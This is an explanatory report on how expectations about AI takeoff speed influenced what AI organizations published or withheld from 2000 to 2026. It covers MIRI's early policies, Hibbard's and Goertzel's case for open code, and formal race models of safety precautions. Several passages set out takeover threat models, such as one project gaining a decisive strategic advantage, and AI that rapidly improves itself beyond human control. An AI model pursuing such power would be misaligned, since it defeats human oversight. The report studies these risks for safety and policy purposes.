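# How beliefs about AI takeoff speed shaped secrecy and openness at AI organizations, 2000 to 2026

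## What is takeoff speed, and why would it affect what a lab discloses?

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who research the risks of advanced AI use the term, and they have disagreed since the 2000s over whether takeoff would take days, years or decades. Organizations that build AI have to decide whether to publish their methods, give away their programs, sell access to their models or even admit that a model exists. Someone who expects a takeoff of one month may weigh those choices differently from someone who expects ten years of steady change.

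A fast (or hard) takeoff lasts minutes to months, which is too short for other people to react or catch up. A slow (or gradual) takeoff lasts years, and weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive. Most of what people now call slow would be moderate on the scale the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, the researcher Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the relevant chapter, gives this scale.

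### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good published the basic argument for a runaway takeoff in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People often drop that condition when they quote the passage.

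The current name for this loop is recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones. Good's argument gives a reason to expect the loop but does not settle how fast it would run. Bostrom put that question as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because investors would take notice and the AI would begin to do the work itself. At a point he called the crossover, the system's own work would become the main source of its improvement. He also thought recalcitrance might fall, partly because of an overhang, meaning unused hardware or known methods that would let capability jump once someone applied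 them. For example, a project with a good program but little hardware could buy more, and an AI that had just learned to read well could take in the whole internet.

Grace found this case weak. She argued that developers would surely have used cheap hardware and the internet on the way to human level, so little of the overhang would remain. She was right at least about the internet, since developers trained language models on a large part of its text well before those models matched people. She also doubted that the crossover would lead to an explosion. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast.

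That figure now looks dated for AI companies. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, reported a poll of 130 of the company's research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, and wrote that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor unaided, had not occurred.

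### Timelines, discontinuity and the number of projects

Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive, and they are independent of takeoff speed. A person who expects human-level AI in 2060 can expect a takeoff of one week or ten years, and so can a person who expects it in 2027. Beliefs about both affect what a lab discloses. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), pointed out that if the critical stage is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will probably have spread by then anyway.

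A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability well above the earlier trend. Writers have often equated it with a fast takeoff. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander defined a hard takeoff as a "subjective discontinuity" in the way research progress turns into ability. His example was an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has started building a ring around the sun by February 1. He later separated the two ideas. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The analyst Tom Davidson had forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year, all without a sudden jump. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*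 also distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of their effects on the world, which can lag.

Another question is whether one project would take off alone or many together. It came up in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded an institute devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventors build on each other's work over decades, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts; Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. A fast takeoff tends to favour a single project and a slow one tends to favour many, though a slow takeoff does not guarantee this. The outcome depends on how quickly the first system gains power compared with the lag before the next one appears. *The polarity problem* centres on this comparison.

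*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) makes the point with a toy model. Each project produces innovations at its own rate and chooses whether to publish them or keep them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project that has kept the most is ahead of every other, even though the rest of the world innovates faster in total. Kokotajlo assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30% chance that one project could then gain the ability to take over the world. He pictured the leading companies "going quiet" early on. By the middle of the process, he wrote, a six-month lead might be worth what 15 to 150 years were worth in the industrial era. (Ten to 100 times six months is only 5 to 50 years, so his range requires progress to have sped up further by then.) In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff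 Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a definition of takeoff speed that could in principle be tested against growth statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely because somebody usually builds a worse version of a technology first, and a somewhat worse version of a very capable AI would still change the world a great deal.

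A takeoff that failed this test would be unusual but not unprecedented. Using estimates of world output, AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two periods in which the economy doubled without ever having doubled before in four times as long. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The same thing probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, but the figures for that period are sparse.

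A takeoff that passes the test as slow can still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so total output rose from 1.01 to 2 over those years, and a little ordinary growth completes the doubling. The takeoff counts as slow, although AI went from about 1% to three quarters of the economy in five years. The test is also limited as a guide to disclosure, because an AI still inside a laboratory may matter a good deal before it affects world output at all.

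### What a laboratory can disclose or withhold

Bostrom describes openness as a vector, with several dimensions that each admit of degrees. A laboratory makes separate choices about:

- ideas, meaning the algorithms, results and insights that researchers put into papers
- code, the programs that train or run a model
- weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it
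- access to a product, through which customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers
- the existence and abilities of internal models, which the developer has built and may already be using
- safety findings, such as dangerous behaviour in a model or a method for preventing it.

Some of these are easier for a developer to reverse than others. A company can limit or cut off access to a product, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and people download new ones quickly. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the public repository Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

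In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, since a reader has trouble rebuilding a working system from a description of it. She also suggested publishing the part of the code that sets out the system's objective, so that the public can judge it, and withholding the part that pursues the objective.

A lab can be secretive about one thing and open about another. It can sell access to a model while keeping the design private, or publish an account of the model's failures without releasing the weights. Bostrom favoured a mixture of openness and secrecy. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was almost entirely good, but worried that openness about science and source code would leave competitors closer together near the end of the race to build advanced AI.

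### From belief to decision

Beliefs about takeoff can affect disclosure decisions through four goals: protecting a careful leader's lead, keeping tools from careless actors, preventing a monopoly, and learning from exposure.

The case for protecting a lead is that it gives a developer time for safety work. In Bostrom's example, making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop and do that work, but one whose rivals have the same algorithms and code may have to choose between skipping it and falling behind. Takeoff speed affects how much a lead is worth. If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer who is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the next one. If disclosure cuts a six-month lead to two months, that ratio falls from 2^(6/*D*) to 2^(2/*D*).

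| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage, six-month lead | Leader's advantage, two-month lead | Rival's advantage if the two-month leader pauses for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.12 times | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4 times | 16 times |

If capability doubles yearly, the leader loses little by disclosing, and even a leader who pauses too long ends up only slightly behind. If it doubles monthly, the same four months amount to a 16-fold difference in capability. The pause lasts six months in every row, but the penalty for being overtaken is larger when takeoff is faster. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has a scale on which one AI is 64 times as capable as another, and both developers are unlikely to improve at exactly the same rate. The middle row is closest to recent experience. Anthropic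 reported in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

A fast takeoff strengthens the case for secrecy about ideas, code and weights, and a slow one weakens it. In a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Alexander made a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argued that being two years behind in an ordinary technology means having slightly worse machines, while in a fast takeoff you might go to sleep with China six months ahead and wake up to find that it has starships. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after AI could do any remote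 job. On that view, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights.

All of this assumes that the leader is the careful one. Bostrom discussed a related idea, that a very safety-minded group might do better without outsiders, and noted that most groups will regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

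Denying tools to careless actors is a separate concern, because they can do harm without ever being close to the lead. In the Slate Star Codex essay, Dr. Good discovers how to build a superhuman AI but holds off in order to test it, and Dr. Amoral downloads Dr. Good's published work and switches it on. Nobody has time to correct this mistake if takeoff is fast, but in a slow takeoff the careless user's system is only somewhat dangerous, many others have comparable systems, and people can respond. Secrecy about code and weights matters most for this concern. Fear of deliberate misuse can lead a lab to withhold the same things, but it doesn't depend on beliefs about takeoff, because a model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous whether takeoff is fast or slow.

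The worry about monopoly usually favours openness. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". This defence suits a slow takeoff, in which many developers stay roughly level and keep each other in check. A fast takeoff makes a monopoly far more dangerous and leaves less time for shared tools to prevent it. Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, expected openly available models to lag too far behind the leader in a rapid takeoff to act as a check. Bostrom argued that openness also improves a small group's odds if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware already exists and only one last idea is missing, because the group can add that idea to everyone else's published work and take the lead.

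Learning from exposure means letting outsiders use or study a system to find out what is wrong with it. Bostrom suspected that developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because capability is tested all the time, so outside scrutiny should help safety most. Gradual progress suits this approach because developers can release a system, watch what happens and fix the next one. A fast takeoff leaves fewer rounds of correction, and lessons from a weak system may not carry over to a much stronger one. But it also makes early warning more valuable, because a government cannot prepare for a month-long takeoff that it does not know has begun. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may therefore want labs to reveal what their internal models can do while keeping the methods secret.

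Expecting a fast takeoff can give a lab reasons for both secrecy and openness, so this belief alone is not enough to predict what the lab will publish. That also depends on whom the lab fears and what it is considering releasing.

### Five tests

A lab may have come up with its stated reason for a decision after making the decision. Five questions help to judge whether a belief about takeoff influenced that decision.

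1. Did the people who decided cite takeoff speed at the time? An explanation given years later is weaker evidence.
2. Did they cite it in private? Public statements also serve to attract staff and customers, and a laboratory that expects a fast takeoff may not want to tell its rivals how close the prize is. Private records, such as the emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged in 2016, therefore carry more weight.
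3. Did the decision change when the belief did? If a laboratory comes to expect gradual progress and goes on withholding exactly what it withheld before, something else was probably behind the policy.
4. Did the decision hold when it became costly? Bostrom observed that a policy of openness which its owner can reverse is no credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI. A promise of secrecy or restraint that lapses once a competitor catches up is open to the same doubt.
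5. Does another motive predict the same act? Openness helps a laboratory to recruit, because researchers like to publish and build reputations, and it brings prestige. Secrecy protects revenue. Where such a motive would have produced the same decision anyway, talk of takeoff adds little to the explanation.

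## What did the first AGI projects keep secret, and why?

In the 2000s only a few small groups were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They had little money and no product to protect, so it is easier to see whether their beliefs about takeoff affected what they published. One was the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in July 2000. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

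### From open source to a private team

Yudkowsky first planned to build AI in the open. On 1 January 2000, he told a mailing list in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000) that open-source development could start an AI industry and lead to smarter-than-human machines, with 2010 as the target date. He already expected recursive self-improvement when he proposed giving the core software away. His full document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), describes a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent.

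His first reason was speed. He thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out humanity, so he wanted AI to arrive first. His second reason was labour, because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. He expected programmers to adopt early versions as a debugging aid, some of them to improve the code, and each good idea to attract more volunteers.

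He was more guarded towards everyone else. He wrote that the easiest path required politicians who did not interfere and supercomputer vendors who "either believe or turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program. He had dropped an earlier idea of running it across the internet, mainly because that would have exposed the project to regulation and protest.

By April 2001 he had reversed the plan. He wrote in a note at the top of the document that the institute did not currently plan to use an open-source method, and that a private research team would design the seed AI. His reason was that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might be possible to build one with fewer people and other resources than he had expected. Open source remained a fallback in case the problem proved harder. He did not write that takeoff would be faster than he had believed, or that open code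 would be dangerous.

That July a member of a mailing list asked him whether part-time volunteers could damage the institute's mission, and whether it would be bad to open-source the early work. Yudkowsky (2001) gave three practical objections to open-sourcing it in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*. He argued that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. It also needs running code that does something impressive, and AGI might take a great deal of programming to reach that point. Finally, open source suits loosely connected contributors, while he thought AI needed a very tightly knit team. He did not mention danger, even though he had been asked whether open-sourcing the work would be bad. In a second reply that day, he wrote that a volunteer might work on isolated parts of the AI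 and still belong to a "closed-source project".

The institute kept its code closed but published its ideas. In May 2000, Yudkowsky used *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) to announce a paper on how to build a seed AI and to ask readers to tell their friends. A related document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, was on the web by August 2001. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design of a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided general intelligence into five levels, from code up to deliberation.

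Yudkowsky's project had little else to withhold, because it had not yet built a thinking machine. His *Milestones for GISAI* (August 2001) gave the first two milestones for a seed AI, which the project had yet to reach. The parts would have to work in isolation, and then they would have to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had choreographed in advance.

The simplest explanation for this record is the one Yudkowsky gave at the time, that he wanted a small, close team. Fear of a fast takeoff does not explain it well. He believed a small team might build a self-improving AI and that the work depended on original design, yet he published his designs. If rivals could have used them, his papers would have been more dangerous than an unfinished program.

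### Hibbard's case for open source

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had been releasing open-source visualization software since 1989, argued against private AI. He agreed that machines would greatly surpass people during this century, but worried that a small group could use them to take dictatorial control of everyone else. He argued that the people who design and fund advanced AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not. The usual protection against corruption in such a position is transparency, which for AI would include an open-source design.

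Hibbard also doubted that a private team could know its AI was safe. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed itself. Hibbard replied that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, where, according to the researcher Shane Legg, nobody can prove what it will achieve. Without a guarantee, Hibbard thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if a proof were possible, he argued, mathematicians would be more likely to find mistakes in it if it were published.

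Hibbard's case depended partly on a slow takeoff. Some might worry that a hard takeoff would leave careful people no time to react, but he answered that progress would be gradual up to human level. He expected the public to get to know voice interfaces and household robots first and begin a serious political debate. Even a human-level AI, he thought, might need years or decades to learn from the world before its intelligence exploded. Democratic governments controlled more technological resources than any other institution, and he expected them to use this time to win the race with an open design.

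The first part of Hibbard's forecast has held up fairly well. People have used voice assistants and chatbots for years, and AI has become a political issue. But private companies, not governments, have led AI development, so his plan for keeping ahead of malicious users lacks the organization that was supposed to carry it out.

He also thought secrecy about nuclear weapons was a poor precedent. Their owners have reason to hold back, he argued, because using them would destroy productive capacity and lose them legitimacy. An elite with superhuman AI would gain power by using it selfishly, and could use it to stop others from building their own. This argument doesn't require a slow takeoff.

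One objection to Hibbard is that reading a program's code does not stop somebody else from running it. If the maker of an open-source word processor mistreats its users, they can switch to a modified copy, but a second copy of a dangerous AI does not protect the people threatened by the first.

### Goertzel and OpenCog

The Singularity Institute was itself sponsoring OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, when Hibbard wrote. It supported the project under the leadership of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had become its director of research in early 2007. The institute therefore had no single policy on open code in these years.

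In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel called a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until an AI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a clever person. He expected the path to that point to be fairly gradual. He rejected the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably cause human extinction. He thought researchers would learn what AGI was like by building early versions and studying them.

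Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who also worked on OpenCog, took this further in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. Two of their nine proposals concerned the pace of change. One was to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. The other was to build advanced AGI sooner rather than later, because hardware and programming tools keep improving and the same ideas would lead to faster change in 20 years' time. This is an overhang argument. Both proposals depend on developers having some control over takeoff speed.

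The first proposal is hard to reconcile with open code. The OpenCog team could choose to go slowly, but anyone who downloaded a working version could run it faster and with less supervision. Goertzel never faced this problem, because OpenCog did not come close to human-level AI. Openness could also bring volunteers to a project that had little money, an advantage Yudkowsky had seen in 2000.

### Do discoveries stay with one project?

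Secrecy about AGI is more useful if one project can get far ahead of the rest. In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one could.

Hanson thought that useful innovations rarely stay with their inventors. Firms copy each other, hire each other's staff and buy what they cannot make. Farming and industry had spread because other people could learn the methods or trade for the products. He expected AI teams to copy and trade in the same way, and he thought AI systems that could share knowledge would beat those that could not. A project that kept to itself would then have to match everyone else's progress on its own.

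Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs would have little to trade, because what one system has learned may not work in another. He also expected the AI itself to make the decisive improvements, within one project and too quickly for people elsewhere to copy them.

Experience since then supports Hanson's view on trade. Rival companies build language models on the same published design, the transformer, and a developer can train one model on the output of another. Yudkowsky's second point is still open, because by mid-2026 no AI had designed its own successor unaided.

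A calculation helps show what each view implies for secrecy. Suppose that rivals learn everything a project discovers after six months, and that the project's total stock of discoveries doubles every *D* months. The share still secret is then 1 − 2^(−6/*D*). If better security lengthens the delay to 12 months, the share rises to 1 − 2^(−12/*D*).

| Stock of discoveries doubles every | Share still secret, six-month delay | Share still secret, 12-month delay |
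|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | 13% |
| 1 year | 29% | 50% |
| 1 month | 98% | more than 99.9% |

When growth is slow, secrecy protects very little. If the project also makes only 5% of the field's discoveries, its secrets are about 0.33% of everything the field has found, and better security raises that to about 0.67%. When growth is very fast, nearly everything is secret whatever the project does, because an ordinary leak comes too late to help anyone. Someone who expects a takeoff of weeks should therefore worry most about what people publish before it starts, because those ideas could let a careless team start the takeoff first.

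A leak is also less dangerous if Hanson is right, since many other teams would have comparable systems. Withholding work may even hurt a project, since other teams have less reason to trade with one that offers nothing in return. The hoarding project in Kokotajlo's later model avoids this harm only while the others keep publishing. Hanson also warned against picturing AI development as a total war, because a team that sees it that way will refuse to cooperate and give its rivals reason to do the same.

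### Danger as a reason for secrecy

By 2011 people at the Singularity Institute were giving danger as a reason not to publish. That February Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows program, and some of Murray's colleagues. According to Karnofsky's notes (2011), he wanted to see patents, publications or commercial products as evidence of ability. They answered that they were trying to get a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one, and that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI "could therefore be dangerous". Karnofsky suggested that they publish or sell innovations in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. They disagreed, but said they were still discussing the question and could change their minds.

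Translation turned out to be more closely related to AGI than Karnofsky assumed. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer in a paper on machine translation, and the transformer became the basis of most later language models. But there is no sign that the institute had a comparable discovery to protect. It was spending about $500,000 a year, and the people Karnofsky interviewed said they were still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project that could cost several million dollars a year. A representative of the institute later complained that Murray's answers had not represented its positions well, although the complaint came up in a discussion of funding.

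In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Much of his criticism bears on secrecy, though he did not mention it. He thought the institute published little for its size and had passed up chances to test itself by producing innovations that outsiders could recognize. He also doubted that AI would make the "discrete jump" that he thought the institute's work depended on. He thought more specialized AI tools might first change the world so much that any earlier theory of Friendly AI would be useless.

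He also objected to the idea of a team working out a theory and then switching on an all-powerful AI without experiments. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. Secrecy makes this worse, since a team that hides its work also gets less outside criticism.

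Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, accepted much of this. He wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that the institute had produced very few peer-reviewed publications before September 2011, and that more were coming in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. In a longer reply that July, he wrote that the case for treating AI as a global risk did not depend on a hard takeoff. He also rejected developing commercial innovations because they would distract the institute from its main work. When Karnofsky suggested developing them a year earlier, Murray's group had answered that it might be dangerous. Both reasons may have been sincere, but the fear of distraction would have kept the institute out of commercial software even if nobody there had feared takeoff.

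Much of what the institute did not publish had never been written. Soon after he became director, Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers had yet to be written. He saw limited value in academic journals, which took months or years to publish a paper and often had fewer readers than a blog. Someone else involved with the institute said that nobody was making a special effort to hide its lists of research problems, which were rough notes from unfinished brainstorming.

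Muehlhauser said that a textbook on Friendly AI should not explain how to build highly dangerous AI, just as scientists should not publish instructions for making a virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people. By early 2013 the institute was deciding case by case whether to publish its research, and a staff member mentioned a meeting the following week about one piece. How much the institute held back is unclear. A reader of the community website LessWrong complained that outsiders could not tell whether it was doing AGI research in secret or doing none at all.

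Meanwhile, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was becoming more open about safety research. In January 2012 Muehlhauser listed several forthcoming chapters and articles in *Q&A #2 with Luke Muehlhauser, Machine Intelligence Research Institute Executive Director* (2012). He was also writing an outline of open problems for researchers around the world to work on. In an October 2013 conversation published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said he needed to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

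A change of belief about takeoff probably did not cause this, since the institute's research summary still described the risk in terms of recursive self-improvement in mid-2012. New management and the need to convince donors are more likely causes. The institute could also publish safety problems while withholding methods for building AGI. MIRI tightened its policy again in 2018, when it adopted nondisclosure by default.

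### Whom to trust

The staff member who described the case-by-case policy in 2013 did not expect the institute's AGI design to be ahead of anyone else's. Secrecy was therefore unlikely to protect a lead, but it could still keep the institute's work from helping people who were less careful.

Goertzel also thought that a hard takeoff was possible, but he gave his code away. Part of the reason is that he expected a more gradual approach to human-level AI than Yudkowsky did. They also disagreed about whom to trust. The institute hoped to assemble an exceptional team that would solve the safety problem before other researchers built AGI without solving it, while Goertzel was willing to let other researchers use and change his software. Hibbard, who expected a slower takeoff than either Goertzel or Yudkowsky, feared the exceptional team because its members would be intensely tempted to serve their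 own interests.

Yudkowsky had once been closer to Goertzel's position. In 2000 he expected an AI that would redesign itself until it surpassed people, but he still wanted strangers to help write it. He wrote that if a believer in the Singularity and a non-believer disagreed about a feature of the software, whoever was right should win.

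## Does theory favour openness in a slow takeoff and secrecy in a fast one?

The arguments so far suggest that a lab should publish if takeoff will be slow and keep quiet if it will be fast. In the 2010s, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began to examine this kind of reasoning more formally. Their work and later models support that rule for some kinds of information, provided that the leading developer is careful and can keep its secrets.

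### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

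A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with haste. When µ = 1, the largest possible gap in skill equals the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

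Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The simplest case has two teams at full enmity.

Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same level of precaution, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, so the team gains ε*s*/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/2, so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/2, which reaches zero at µ = 2.

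If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risks because it seldom wins, and its carelessness does harm only if it wins. Each team sets its precautions at half its capability, and the risk is 1 − µ/3 for µ up to 2 and 4/(3µ²) beyond that.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one wins, but its precautions can only equal its lead. If it took more, its rival could overtake it and still have some chance of a safe AI. When precautions equal the lead, the rival can draw level only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/3 for µ up to 1 and 1/µ − 1/(3µ²) for larger µ.

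| µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowledge raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, can see that carelessness would benefit it and cuts its precautions. Without any such knowledge, it has to act as if it were average.

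In the general formulas for *n* teams below, *x* is a team's own capability, Δ is the gap between the top two teams, and *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. Precautions cannot exceed 1, so the formulas change once µ is large enough.

| What teams know | Winner's precautions | Risk of disaster, small µ | Risk of disaster, large µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 0, from µ = *en* |
| Own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) | *k*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*), from µ = *k* |
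| All capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*), from µ = *e* |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. At µ = 1 and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% if teams know nothing, and from 67% to 83% in the other two cases. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

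### What the race model implies about takeoff

The model does not represent time, so it cannot be used to compare a fast takeoff with a slow one. Its stand-in for a fast takeoff is the assumption that the first AI will be so powerful that the race ends when somebody builds it. The winning team's precautions then determine the outcome for everyone, with no second try.

One way to represent a slower takeoff is to lower the enmity, since a team that comes second would still have customers and some influence. Even under secrecy, a lab usually has some idea of its own progress, so the realistic comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. (In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.) With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 56% with secrecy and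 42% with openness. This fits the simple rule, but secrecy is safer again if µ is 4, with a risk of 5% compared with 12% for openness.

These figures concern knowledge of how capable each team is. Publishing methods, by contrast, brings the teams' capabilities closer together. For two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 42% to 67% if shared code reduced µ from 2 to 1.

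Some later researchers questioned whether the race has a single finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, suggested that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. They noted that coming second can even be an advantage, because a late entrant learns from the leader's research and from the market's response. In such a race, a company with a narrow lead is still tempted to hurry, while one far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that a player's position affects its choices, although the finding came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race.

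The teams in the 2013 model also choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other over time, and openness about progress looks much better. A firm willing to stop if its rival stops must be able to see that the rival has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, both may race on until disaster. But faster news is not always better, because it can tempt firms that trust each other only moderately to each wait for proof that the other has stopped.

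In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled firms that can pause and start again. They found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness covers much that the race model leaves out. Bostrom thought almost any kind of openness would be beneficial in the short run. Ideas and software cost next to nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people use them. He expected the gain to be small because so much AI research was already public.

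Over a longer period, openness could reduce research, since a company earns less from discoveries it gives away. Bostrom thought companies would still have other incentives to do research. Doing original research teaches a company to use other people's, and the inventor of a method can profit from it while rivals are still learning to copy it. His best guess was that one lab's decision to be more open would speed up AI progress, but he was unsure whether a rule that made every lab more open would do the same.

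For the long run, he distinguished the control problem, which is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get whoever commands it to use it for the common good. Openness makes the control problem harder because it leaves the leading developer with close rivals. That developer cannot pause without being overtaken, and it may have to reject safety methods that make its AI less effective. If a safe AI ran 100 times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it.

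Openness has mixed effects on the political problem. It makes a small group less likely to monopolize advanced AI, which Bostrom counted as an advantage. But many independent powers may find it harder to coordinate, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe if some future weapon is much easier to use than to defend against. He also doubted that many AI systems would keep each other in check. Developers who share code may all build systems with the same flaw. On balance, he judged that the political effects of closer competition would increase the risk of catastrophe.

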